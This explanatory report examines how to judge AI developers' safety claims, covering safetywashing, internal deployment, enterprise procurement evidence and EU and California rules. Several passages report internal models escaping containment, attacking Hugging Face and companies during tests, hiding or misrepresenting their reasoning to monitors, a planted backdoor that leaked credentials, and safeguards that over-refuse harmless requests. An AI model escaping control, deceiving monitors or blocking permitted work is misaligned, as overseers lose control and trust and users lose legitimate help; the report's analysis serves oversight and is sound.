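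Less than four months later, OpenAI issued a warning about its own model, Astra, and slowed its release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip," because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic had just said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. OpenAI released Astra widely in September, consistent with Altman's stated preference, but at first limited the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. Altman's remark is therefore a poor argument against restricted access, since his own company adopted it once it had a model with similar abilities, and the suspicion behind the remark now applies to both companies.

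The commercial timing of safety claims gives critics another reason to discount them. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes two weeks in which both companies warned that AI was outpacing regulation, released their most powerful models yet, offered free tools to attract developers and filed confidential papers to sell shares. In September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* described the companies' need to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably risky. Safeguards also help sell the product directly. In the introduction to its launch page for Fable 5.2, Anthropic says that safeguards allow it to offer the model to all users, and it also announces a lower price.

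Some people who build these systems reject the charge that the fear is invented. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that AI developers sincerely believe their work could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt." He added that many executives tone down their fears for the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Fortune (2026) quoted a similar warning that the most senior employees are the most worried. In that account, researchers have no reliable way to align the systems, but companies keep building them because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

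Coxon had given up his job, so he had little to gain from promoting Anthropic's products. But a sincere warning can still sell a product, and more disclosure would not settle how much each motive contributes. It is more useful to ask whether anyone without a product to sell has confirmed the claim. The danger has been partly confirmed in this way. According to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, and OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible. The attack is good evidence that such models can do serious damage, but it is no evidence that the safeguards on the public versions work. A developer that announces both together may get credit for the safeguards because the danger is real.

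### Safetywashing

A developer can also misrepresent improvements in capability as advances in safety, with or without intending to mislead. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this safetywashing in their paper of that name. They tested how easily it could happen by checking whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything separate from general ability.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined these into one capability score per model using principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of test results that varies most across the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation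 of 100% would mean that the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

Several supposed safety tests turned out to be largely capability tests. MT-Bench, which scores conversations by how well they fit human preferences and which researchers used to measure alignment, had a 78.7% correlation with a combined score from twelve capability tests. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the correlation was 81.2%. The capability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average. That comparison slightly overstates the overlap, because a combined score is less noisy than any single test, but the overlap is still large. A company could have reported progress on both benchmarks by training a bigger model, without doing any additional safety work.

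Three bias benchmarks, by contrast, had correlations with capability between −37% and 33%. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, the correlation was −66.8%, so more capable models were usually more sycophantic. The choice of questions within a benchmark could also matter a great deal. BBQ, a bias test, includes questions with enough context to have a clear answer, as a contrast to its ambiguous ones. Scores on the clear questions had a correlation of 76.8% with capability, yet Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had cited them as a measure of safety.

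The study used models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are now more than two years old, and it cannot show why a particular company's score rose. But its question of whether a more capable model would have improved on a measure anyway applies to any launch. For some measures in recent system cards, the answer is clearly no. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but harder to monitor, and the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused SecureBio's requests even though it was highly capable in biology. Refusal rates and monitorability are therefore harder to safetywash than accuracy on trivia, although over-refusal can inflate a refusal rate.

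Disclosure would answer most of this complaint. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation between new safety benchmarks and capability. A developer could publish that number beside its safety score so readers could discount improvements that probably came from capability alone.

### Protections inside the company

A launch document mostly describes protections for the model that customers use. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models. Internal use is already routine at Anthropic, where staff relied heavily on both Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 for coding, AI agent tasks and generating data, according to Axios. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it trains as a standard part of its research.

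Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, raised concerns about safety testing at a briefing in Washington in late September. Gioino (2026) reports in *We can't trust them completely* that Chan said models inside the laboratories have not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that companies often have not deployed internal safeguards. He thought this may have contributed to recent incidents, which he did not name. He also doubted that tests published before a launch represent how companies have actually used the model. Chan and Manning had ties to the developers, having just published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders.

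OpenAI and Anthropic have both confirmed part of this account. OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test in which its models broke into Hugging Face, and its own report showed that its monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. Anthropic said its models were running without the monitoring and classifiers used on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. In late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

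Turning off some protections for a test is legitimate, since refusals and blocks would hide what a model can do. But that reason does not apply to the monitoring, which can record an attack without preventing the test. It also does not excuse a weak barrier between the test and the internet, because that barrier matters most when the other protections are off.

The companies have since described more of their internal protections. OpenAI listed monitoring of everything Astra does, including its reasoning, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. An appendix on internal monitoring in Anthropic's August report covers automated review of past activity, isolated environments for training and tests, and classifiers that can block actions. But Anthropic also makes the objection harder to dismiss by arguing in the same report that, for the known and context-dependent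 kinds of misalignment, catastrophic harm is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use. If so, the protections most prominent in a launch post address the smaller part of that risk.

The amount of detail still varies widely. In the OpenAI system card for Astra, the chapter on internal deployment is less than a page long, while the one on monitorability is more than 25. The November card also has a chapter on internal deployment, and a day after publishing it OpenAI released *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI plans to contain models during research, and to test their alignment and monitor them closely once staff begin to use them.

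Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Her Axios article of 24 November draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the companies, who told her that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some of the models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff think the problem is fixable, some would keep future models for internal use only, and others want the companies to stop training new ones.

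Mills's sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of two large workforces. But their account is consistent with the companies' own admissions and with the warnings that named researchers gave in September. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It also pointed to its training delay. Neither company disputed that employees have these doubts, and Anthropic largely conceded the critics' point about internal use.

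Developers could partly answer this objection by publishing which protections were running during each internal test and which ones staff can switch off. Readers would still have to take the answer on trust. Thousands of customers can try to disprove a claim that Anthropic or OpenAI makes about a public model, but nobody outside Anthropic can do the same for Model 2 unless the company invites them.

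## What business customers ask for

Large customers have leverage that the public lacks because they can refuse to buy until they get an answer. The questionnaires and contract terms that buyers and their trade bodies have published since 2024 show that buyers mostly want to know where their data goes and how much warning they will get before a product changes. They ask much less about how hard the model is to jailbreak.

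### What the documents request

Banks have written some of the most detailed requests, because regulators expect them to manage the risks of the technology they buy. In 2024, FS-ISAC, an association through which financial firms share information about security threats, published a questionnaire for AI vendors, written with help from people at Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Mastercard and other firms. FS-ISAC's *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024) explains that a bank first rates its planned use from 1 to 3 in five respects, such as how much confidential data it involves and how closely it ties into the business. The highest of the five ratings determines how many questions the vendor gets. An internal experiment might need only the basic set, while a product that writes to customers needs the fullest set, which adds questions on data retention, change management and logs.

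The questions fall into seven categories, including privacy, model training and validation, information security, and the vendor's own suppliers. No category is devoted to misuse or jailbreaks, although questions about validation or moderation might touch on them. The answers aren't scored, so two banks could read the same answers and reach opposite decisions. FS-ISAC's later guidance, *More Opportunity, Less Risk* (2025), comes closer to addressing the safety stack, with steps for writing test plans and tracking model vulnerabilities.

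AFME, a European trade body for banks and other financial firms, wrote eight recommendations for technology vendors with help from several global banks. AFME's *Building AI for the Financial Sector* urges vendors to announce AI features early, release them separately from other updates, and let the bank switch them on and off for particular users. The banks also want to know what vendors do with the banks' data, where vendors use AI in their own supply chains, and how the models work.

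These requests follow from rules such as the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. AFME explains that a bank has to assess every release that contains generative AI, however minor the feature, so one small addition can delay a large update. It also asks vendors not to exaggerate how much AI they use, since a false claim still triggers a full assessment. None of the eight recommendations concerns jailbreak results, probably in part because AFME is addressing software vendors in general, and many of them buy their models from a developer and could not produce such results themselves.

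Companies in other industries can use general questionnaires. The SIG, a standard set of more than 600 questions for vendors, gained a section on AI in 2024, according to a guide by GLACIS. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) covers governance, security, privacy and resilience. It is based on a list of 247 control objectives in 18 areas, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). A list that long can cover attacks on models, but the vendor can fill in the questionnaire itself, and from the answer "yes, we test for jailbreaks" the buyer can't learn how many succeeded.

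The US government has put its requests into a proposed contract clause. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, published a first draft in March 2026. It covered the sources of AI systems, data use, change management and performance, and would have overridden the seller's own terms on AI (Crowell & Moring, *AI for Government*, 2026). In June, the GSA narrowed the clause's title from safeguarding "Artificial Intelligence Systems" to safeguarding data within large language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The June draft mainly covered data protection, intellectual property and "ethical" AI development (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026).

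Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still objected. The disputes concerned "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA then issued the clause ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The final language includes some of the changes industry groups wanted and took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Neither draft made resistance to jailbreaks a headline subject, even though the GSA had enough power to rewrite a seller's terms.

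Commentators think buyers should demand more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments require independent audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. It also recommends that governments require frontier developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI. An insurer that must pay for failures has a reason to check a developer's safeguards before covering it. In January 2026, however, insurers had pending requests to governments about excluding AI risks from their policies. Two of the paper's many authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the insurance recommendation.

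Many buyers would struggle to use better evidence if they got it. *72% of Banks Don't Know Which Vendors Use AI* (2026) cites a survey by Ncontracts, a compliance software company, in which 72% of financial institutions were only "partially aware" of which vendors use AI, so the headline is too strong. No respondent felt extremely confident about managing the risk. According to the post, most vendor-risk teams have one or two people overseeing more than 300 vendors. The site that published it sells templates for this work and has a reason to stress the problem. Still, a team of that size will find it much easier to collect certificates than to test models.

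### What the usual evidence proves

A **SOC 2 report** is an independent accountant's opinion on a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over related matters such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period of months. The report can show, for example, that the company removes former employees' access to customer data. The standard criteria don't specify how often a model must resist jailbreak attempts, so a developer could get a favorable report even if its model is easy to jailbreak.

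**ISO/IEC 42001** is an international standard for managing AI. A certified company has assigned responsibilities, assessed the risks of its AI systems and set up a process for dealing with them. That process may well cover jailbreaks, but the certificate does not establish that the resulting protections work. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, vendors can extend either of these assessments to cover more AI-specific controls. The first level of STAR for AI is a self-assessment.

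In a **penetration test**, hired specialists try to break into a company's systems. Their report lists the flaws they found within an agreed scope and on certain dates. A traditional test targets networks, websites and programming interfaces, so an excellent result may mean only that outsiders cannot steal customer data. Some testers now attack the AI model as well, and buyers can check the report's scope to see whether the test included this.

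**Data-retention terms** limit how long the developer keeps prompts and answers, and usually what else it may do with them. A customer can sue if the developer breaks these terms, but is unlikely to find out. Strict terms can also conflict with safety monitoring. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for its most capable models, so a buyer that insists on immediate deletion may have to use a less capable one.

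An **indemnity** is a promise to cover certain legal costs. AI developers' standard indemnities mainly cover claims that the model's output infringes copyright. They may be worth a lot of money, but they are no evidence of how often the safeguards fail. A buyer could negotiate a broader indemnity covering leaked data or harmful answers, and a developer's refusal to sign one would be at least mildly informative.

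**AIUC-1**, a standard for AI agents created by the AI Underwriting Company, comes closest to testing the safety stack. It requires outside testers to attack the product, including with jailbreaks, and to repeat the tests regularly. A certificate covers only a particular product, such as a customer-service agent, and not everything else built on the same model. The buyer also needs the test results, because a certificate does not show how many attacks got through or how skilled the attackers were.

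Buyers can also look up public grades. RiskRubric.ai, a project of the Cloud Security Alliance, launched with grades from A to F for more than 40 models, based partly on at least 200 adversarial prompts for each. These grades are more direct evidence about jailbreaks than a SOC 2 report. But each grade combines several kinds of risk, and a few hundred prompts can't show whether a model would resist an attacker who keeps adapting.

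All of this evidence goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. A SOC 2 report on office procedures stays accurate longer than a test of a classifier that the developer retrains every month.

### The buyer's own risks

Safety claims in launch announcements are mostly about harm to the public, such as a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack. Business customers have their own problems, and need different evidence for each.

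| Risk to the buyer | Evidence to request | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection: the model obeys instructions hidden in a customer's document | Attack success rates over repeated attempts, with tools like those the buyer will connect | New attacks, and weaknesses in the buyer's own software |
| Leaked data | Retention and training terms, a SOC 2 Type 2 report, and a list of suppliers that receive the data | Whether staff follow the rules between audits |
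| Harmful output under the buyer's name | Error rates on questions from the buyer's industry, and access to logs | Rare errors, and customers who provoke them on purpose |
| Blocked work | Refusal rates for harmless requests in the buyer's field, with all classifiers on, and the terms for trusted access | Refusals after the next update |
| Silent changes to a model or classifier | Dated version numbers for both, a change log, and a notice period in the contract | Changes the developer considers too small to announce |
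| Sudden loss of access | The grounds for suspension, the notice period, and a backup that the buyer has tested | Government orders and emergencies that override the contract |

Customers of Claude Fable 5 experienced the last risk in June 2026, when the model became unavailable. Replacing a model takes longer than many companies expect. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system within the past year. Among those, 70% said the swap had taken at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36% said more than a month, and only 13% said it had been almost effortless. Most of these swaps appear to have been planned upgrades, so a company that loses its model overnight could have more trouble.

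The same figures help explain why banks want notice of changes. If an application needs weeks of repair after its owner deliberately changes the model, it may also break when the developer changes the model or a classifier without notice.

Buyers who ask only for stronger safeguards can easily overlook the harmless requests that those safeguards block. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives an example from a supplier's own tests. Scale, which provides training data and tests, trained one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models to resist misuse, then tried it on 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that looked similar. The risk score fell from 25.8 to 15.3, but the over-refusal score rose from 8.0% to 12.5%. The first stage of training had cut the risk score to 20.8 without adding refusals, so the extra refusals came with the later reductions in risk. Ordinary customers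 would probably see fewer refusals, because Scale chose harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. A buyer should still ask for both scores, measured on the same version of the model.

A company can avoid some of these risks by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own servers. The developer then cannot change the model or cut off access, and prompts can stay on the company's servers. But the company may have to supply the classifiers and monitoring that a provider would otherwise run. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warned of this.

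The company must also check that it has the right file. Someone may have modified the model after it left the original developer, and changes such as compression can weaken its protections without hurting its performance on ordinary tasks. Researchers at the security firm ProjectDiscovery used public data and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in a small open model, which later leaked a project's credentials. Ordinary tests may never trigger such a backdoor. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise companies to check the file's cryptographic signature before testing the model's behavior, and to record a missing signature as an open risk.

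### The Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy

Buyers would find it easier to compare suppliers if everyone used the same list of risks. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, launched an Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) sets out its five areas:

- Cybersecurity, such as help with attacks and malicious use of connected tools.
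- Data protection, such as disclosure of personal information or training data.
- Content, such as material on self-harm or weapons.
- Human-AI interaction, such as deception and sycophancy.
- Bias, such as profiling people.

The joint paper from Microsoft and NVIDIA had used the same five areas in October and divided them into 30 specific risks. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced that paper as help for companies that run open-weight models. Many of the risks also apply to a model that a company rents.

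Artificial Analysis has so far tested only part of the list. The first version of its Safety Index, a public score released on the same day, omits data protection, human-AI interaction and bias, and leaves malicious tool calls for later. The firm began with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse, because the right response to other requests can depend on context or judgment. For example, a bank employee may have a good reason to look up a customer's address. This is a sensible place to start a public ranking, but it postpones testing much of what a bank would worry about, including leaked account details and unfair treatment of loan applicants.

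Besides NVIDIA and Microsoft, 24 organisations support the launch. They include security companies such as Cisco and CrowdStrike, model developers such as AI21 and Reflection, and the research organisation MITRE. None is a bank or insurer, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also missing. Many supporters both buy and sell AI, but the list is better evidence of what suppliers think customers need than of what customers have asked for.

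Some supporters also have a stake in the tests. Scale created FORTRESS, the test it used on the Nemotron model, and Artificial Analysis includes a version of FORTRESS in its index. Scale has also shown how a neglected part of the taxonomy could be measured. It wrote 260 requests to profile people by guessed traits, such as religion or national origin, and paired each with a lawful version of the same task. After training, another Nemotron model still completed 99.8% of the lawful requests. It declined 59% of the profiling requests on the first try, up from 8%, but the 41% it did not decline would matter to a customer such as a lender.

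### A bank chooses a model for customer service

Suppose a bank wants an AI assistant to answer questions about cards and fees, and to look up a customer's recent payments. It is considering two models from different developers, each of which would run its model on its own servers. Because the assistant will write to customers, the bank sends both developers the fullest version of the FS-ISAC questionnaire. Both return neat answers along with a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so the bank has no obvious way to choose between them.

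The bank can learn more from its own tests:

- **Blocked work.** It removes personal details from several thousand old conversations and runs them through both models. It makes sure to include worried customers who ask how thieves copy cards, since a classifier might mistake them for thieves.
- **Answers under its name.** Staff compare the answers with the bank's real fees and rules, and try to talk the assistant into promising a refund. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount.
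- **Prompt injection.** With the developer's permission, testers hide instructions in the kinds of documents and messages that the assistant will read. The permission matters because the developer's monitoring might otherwise treat the test as an attack and restrict the account.
- **Loss of access.** The bank switches the assistant to the second model for a day and sees what breaks.

An assistant that passes every test may still make many false promises in use. If it makes a false promise in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent tests is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once *p* is about 1%. After 300 clean tests, the bank can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. But if the assistant handles a million conversations a year, a rate just under 1% would still produce almost 10,000 false promises. To be equally confident that the rate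 is below 0.01%, the bank would need about 30,000 clean tests. Even then, the calculation holds only for customers who resemble those in the tests, not for a fraudster who keeps rewording a request until something works.

The bank must take other things wholly or partly on trust:

- **Data handling.** The SOC 2 report gives some assurance about access to data, but the bank cannot watch the developer delete a conversation.
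- **Universal jailbreaks.** The bank can try a few known jailbreaks. It cannot repeat weeks of work by specialists, so it depends on the developer's figures and on any outside testers.
- **Changes to classifiers.** If the bank reruns the same test conversations every night, it may notice that refusals have jumped. It will not know why unless the developer explains.
- **Protections inside the developer.** The bank has no practical way to check who could steal the model's weights, or which safeguards are on when the developer's staff use the model.

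The bank can build the assistant so that it depends less on this trust. If the software lets the model see only the logged-in customer's payments, a successful prompt injection cannot expose anyone else's. If the model has no way to move money, a jailbreak cannot make it do so. Human staff can approve refunds. These limits work whichever model the bank picks, and whether or not the claims in its system card are true.

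If the two models then perform about equally well, the bank should prefer the developer that gives its classifiers version numbers and promises to give notice before changing them. The bank would know when its test results no longer applied and could rerun the tests before its customers noticed any difference.

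## What regulators ask for

Regulators can sometimes order a developer to answer questions and fine it for false answers, while a bank that dislikes the answers can only take its business elsewhere. Regulators in the European Union and California already have such powers over developers of the most capable models, and New York's will have them from 1 January 2027, but the US federal government relies mostly on developers' promises.

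Regulators make four kinds of demands. A duty to publish requires a developer to release a document that anyone can read, though the developer writes it. A duty to hand over evidence requires it to show an authority material that the public may never see. A duty to be tested requires it to let someone else examine the model or its protections. A ban on false statements requires no document or test, but it makes the developer answerable for whatever it chooses to claim. A developer can meet one of these requirements without being subject to the others. It could publish an excellent system card for a model that no outsider had examined, or give a regulator a damning test result without telling its customers.

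### The EU AI Act

The European Commission has the widest powers. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. The AI Act applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The company must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, give key information to firms that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

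Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk." The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including documented red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks.

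The EU AI Act requires developers to publish very little of the information it asks them for. They must publish a summary of their training data, but they may share red-teaming results with the AI Office alone. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore publish more about jailbreaks in their system cards than the Act requires.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and demand access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to the Chinese business report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan,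 2026) notes that refusing an information request can be enough for a fine.

Article 101 also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, which *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) sums up as half-truths. This is the closest the Act comes to banning false safety claims, and it protects the Commission more than customers. A developer that exaggerates in a launch post does not break this rule unless it repeats the exaggeration in reply to a formal request. Customers have to rely on the EU's separate consumer law, which prohibits misleading advertising.

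### What developers must show under the Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how much red-teaming is enough or what makes a protection adequate. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

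A company that signs the safety and security chapter has to write a framework for managing risk, much like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For each new model, it also sends the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the day of release. In the report, it explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It also describes its evaluations, its protections and the limits of those protections. The protections have to be robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking.

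This is close to what Anthropic did voluntarily in its ASL-3 report. A developer that relies on its classifiers would have to state that its safety case depends on them and give evidence that they are effective enough to support it. But the Code sets no maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable, and the AI Office decides whether the developer's explanation is good enough.

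The Code also comes closest to a general requirement that models be tested. Signatories must test their own models and also bring in qualified, independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through this process or they looked for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one. A developer that used no outside evaluator must justify this in the Model Report. After release, signatories must also give some independent researchers free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest protections. That access would be particularly useful for a model like GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI found its reasoning less informative than its predecessor's.

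Customers see much less than the AI Office. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A bank choosing between two models therefore can't get the full reports just by asking the AI Office, even though they might contain much of the information it couldn't get through its questionnaire.

### Enforcement in Europe so far

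The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

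The European Commission asked AI developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described these questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Protection against theft is one of the gaps in launch documents.

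Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, so a developer's absence from the list would be little evidence about its safety. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. TIC's en la Web gives that number for the requests as a whole, which makes the safety inquiry sound broader than it was.

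The letters were titled "Simple request for information." A company that ignores one does not face a fine straight away, but Euractiv explains that the Commission can send a second request and fine a company that fails to answer it. The Commission can also go on to evaluate models or order changes.

On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Regnier said it was time for developers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. A recall is the strongest measure in the Act, and *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned one publicly in connection with specific incidents.

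That threat would be hard to carry out often, because the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. It has also opened complaint channels for the public, firms that build on a model, and whistleblowers who work with a developer. With so few staff, the office may learn more from a well-placed whistleblower than from another long document.

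The Hugging Face attack raised doubts about whether the EU would hear of problems in time. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. But Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice arrived after the post or the Commission did not pass it on to Parliament.

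These accounts describe questions, warnings and new channels for complaints, but no fines, orders to change a model or compulsory evaluations. Developers therefore have little idea yet how the Commission would judge evidence that a safety stack works.

### California's SB 53

California relies much more on publication. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers," companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The strictest requirements apply to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

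California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law's text, available as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must address, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the protections for each, the use of outside assessors, the security of the weights and the risks of internal use. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved. System cards began as a voluntary practice, but one that contains the required information now counts as this report.

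The law does not require developers to have their models tested by outside assessors. A developer must describe its approach to using such assessors, but if none took part, it can comply by reporting that. It also does not have to publish a jailbreak success rate or count the harmless requests its classifiers block.

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and the state can penalise them if they don't. A developer may still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. This partly answers the objection that developers can rewrite their rules when the rules become inconvenient.

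The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to use this provision in February 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company treated as High-risk in cybersecurity, without protections against misalignment that its framework required at that level. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company meant those protections only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The allegation is not a finding by the state, but the dispute shows that companies have an incentive to write vague frameworks, because precise commitments are easier for critics to enforce and leave a company less room to choose a convenient reading later.

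Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries cover some of the activity that launch documents neglect. But they are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so they can't reassure customers or outside researchers.

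All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow because most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. From what is publicly known, the attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside those categories. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

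### California's ban on false statements

SB 53's ban on false statements is its most directly relevant provision for launch claims. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make one about its compliance with its own framework. A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Lawmakers added this defence as they narrowed the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

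Suppose a large developer announces that outside experts found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons, although a contractor had found one a week earlier. The claim concerns catastrophic risk, and a court would probably consider the omission material. If the people who approved the announcement knew about the finding, the developer could hardly claim to have acted in good faith. If no one had read the contractor's message yet, the developer would have a better defence, but the state could ask whether it was reasonable to publish without checking.

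A vaguer claim is safer for the company, because if the developer had announced only its "strongest safeguards to date," the state would have to show that this loose comparison misled people. The ban also covers only catastrophic risk, so it probably wouldn't apply to a false figure for over-refusal, or to most false claims about prompt injection unless the injected instructions could lead to a disaster on the scale the law describes.

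Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a customer who bought the model because of a false claim would need to rely on another law. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer is subject to the ban but not the fine. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for Anthropic or OpenAI the share is far smaller. Bad publicity would probably cost them more, and so would another lawsuit in which a customer or shareholder used the violation as evidence.

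The Attorney General must also find out that a statement was false. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published one.

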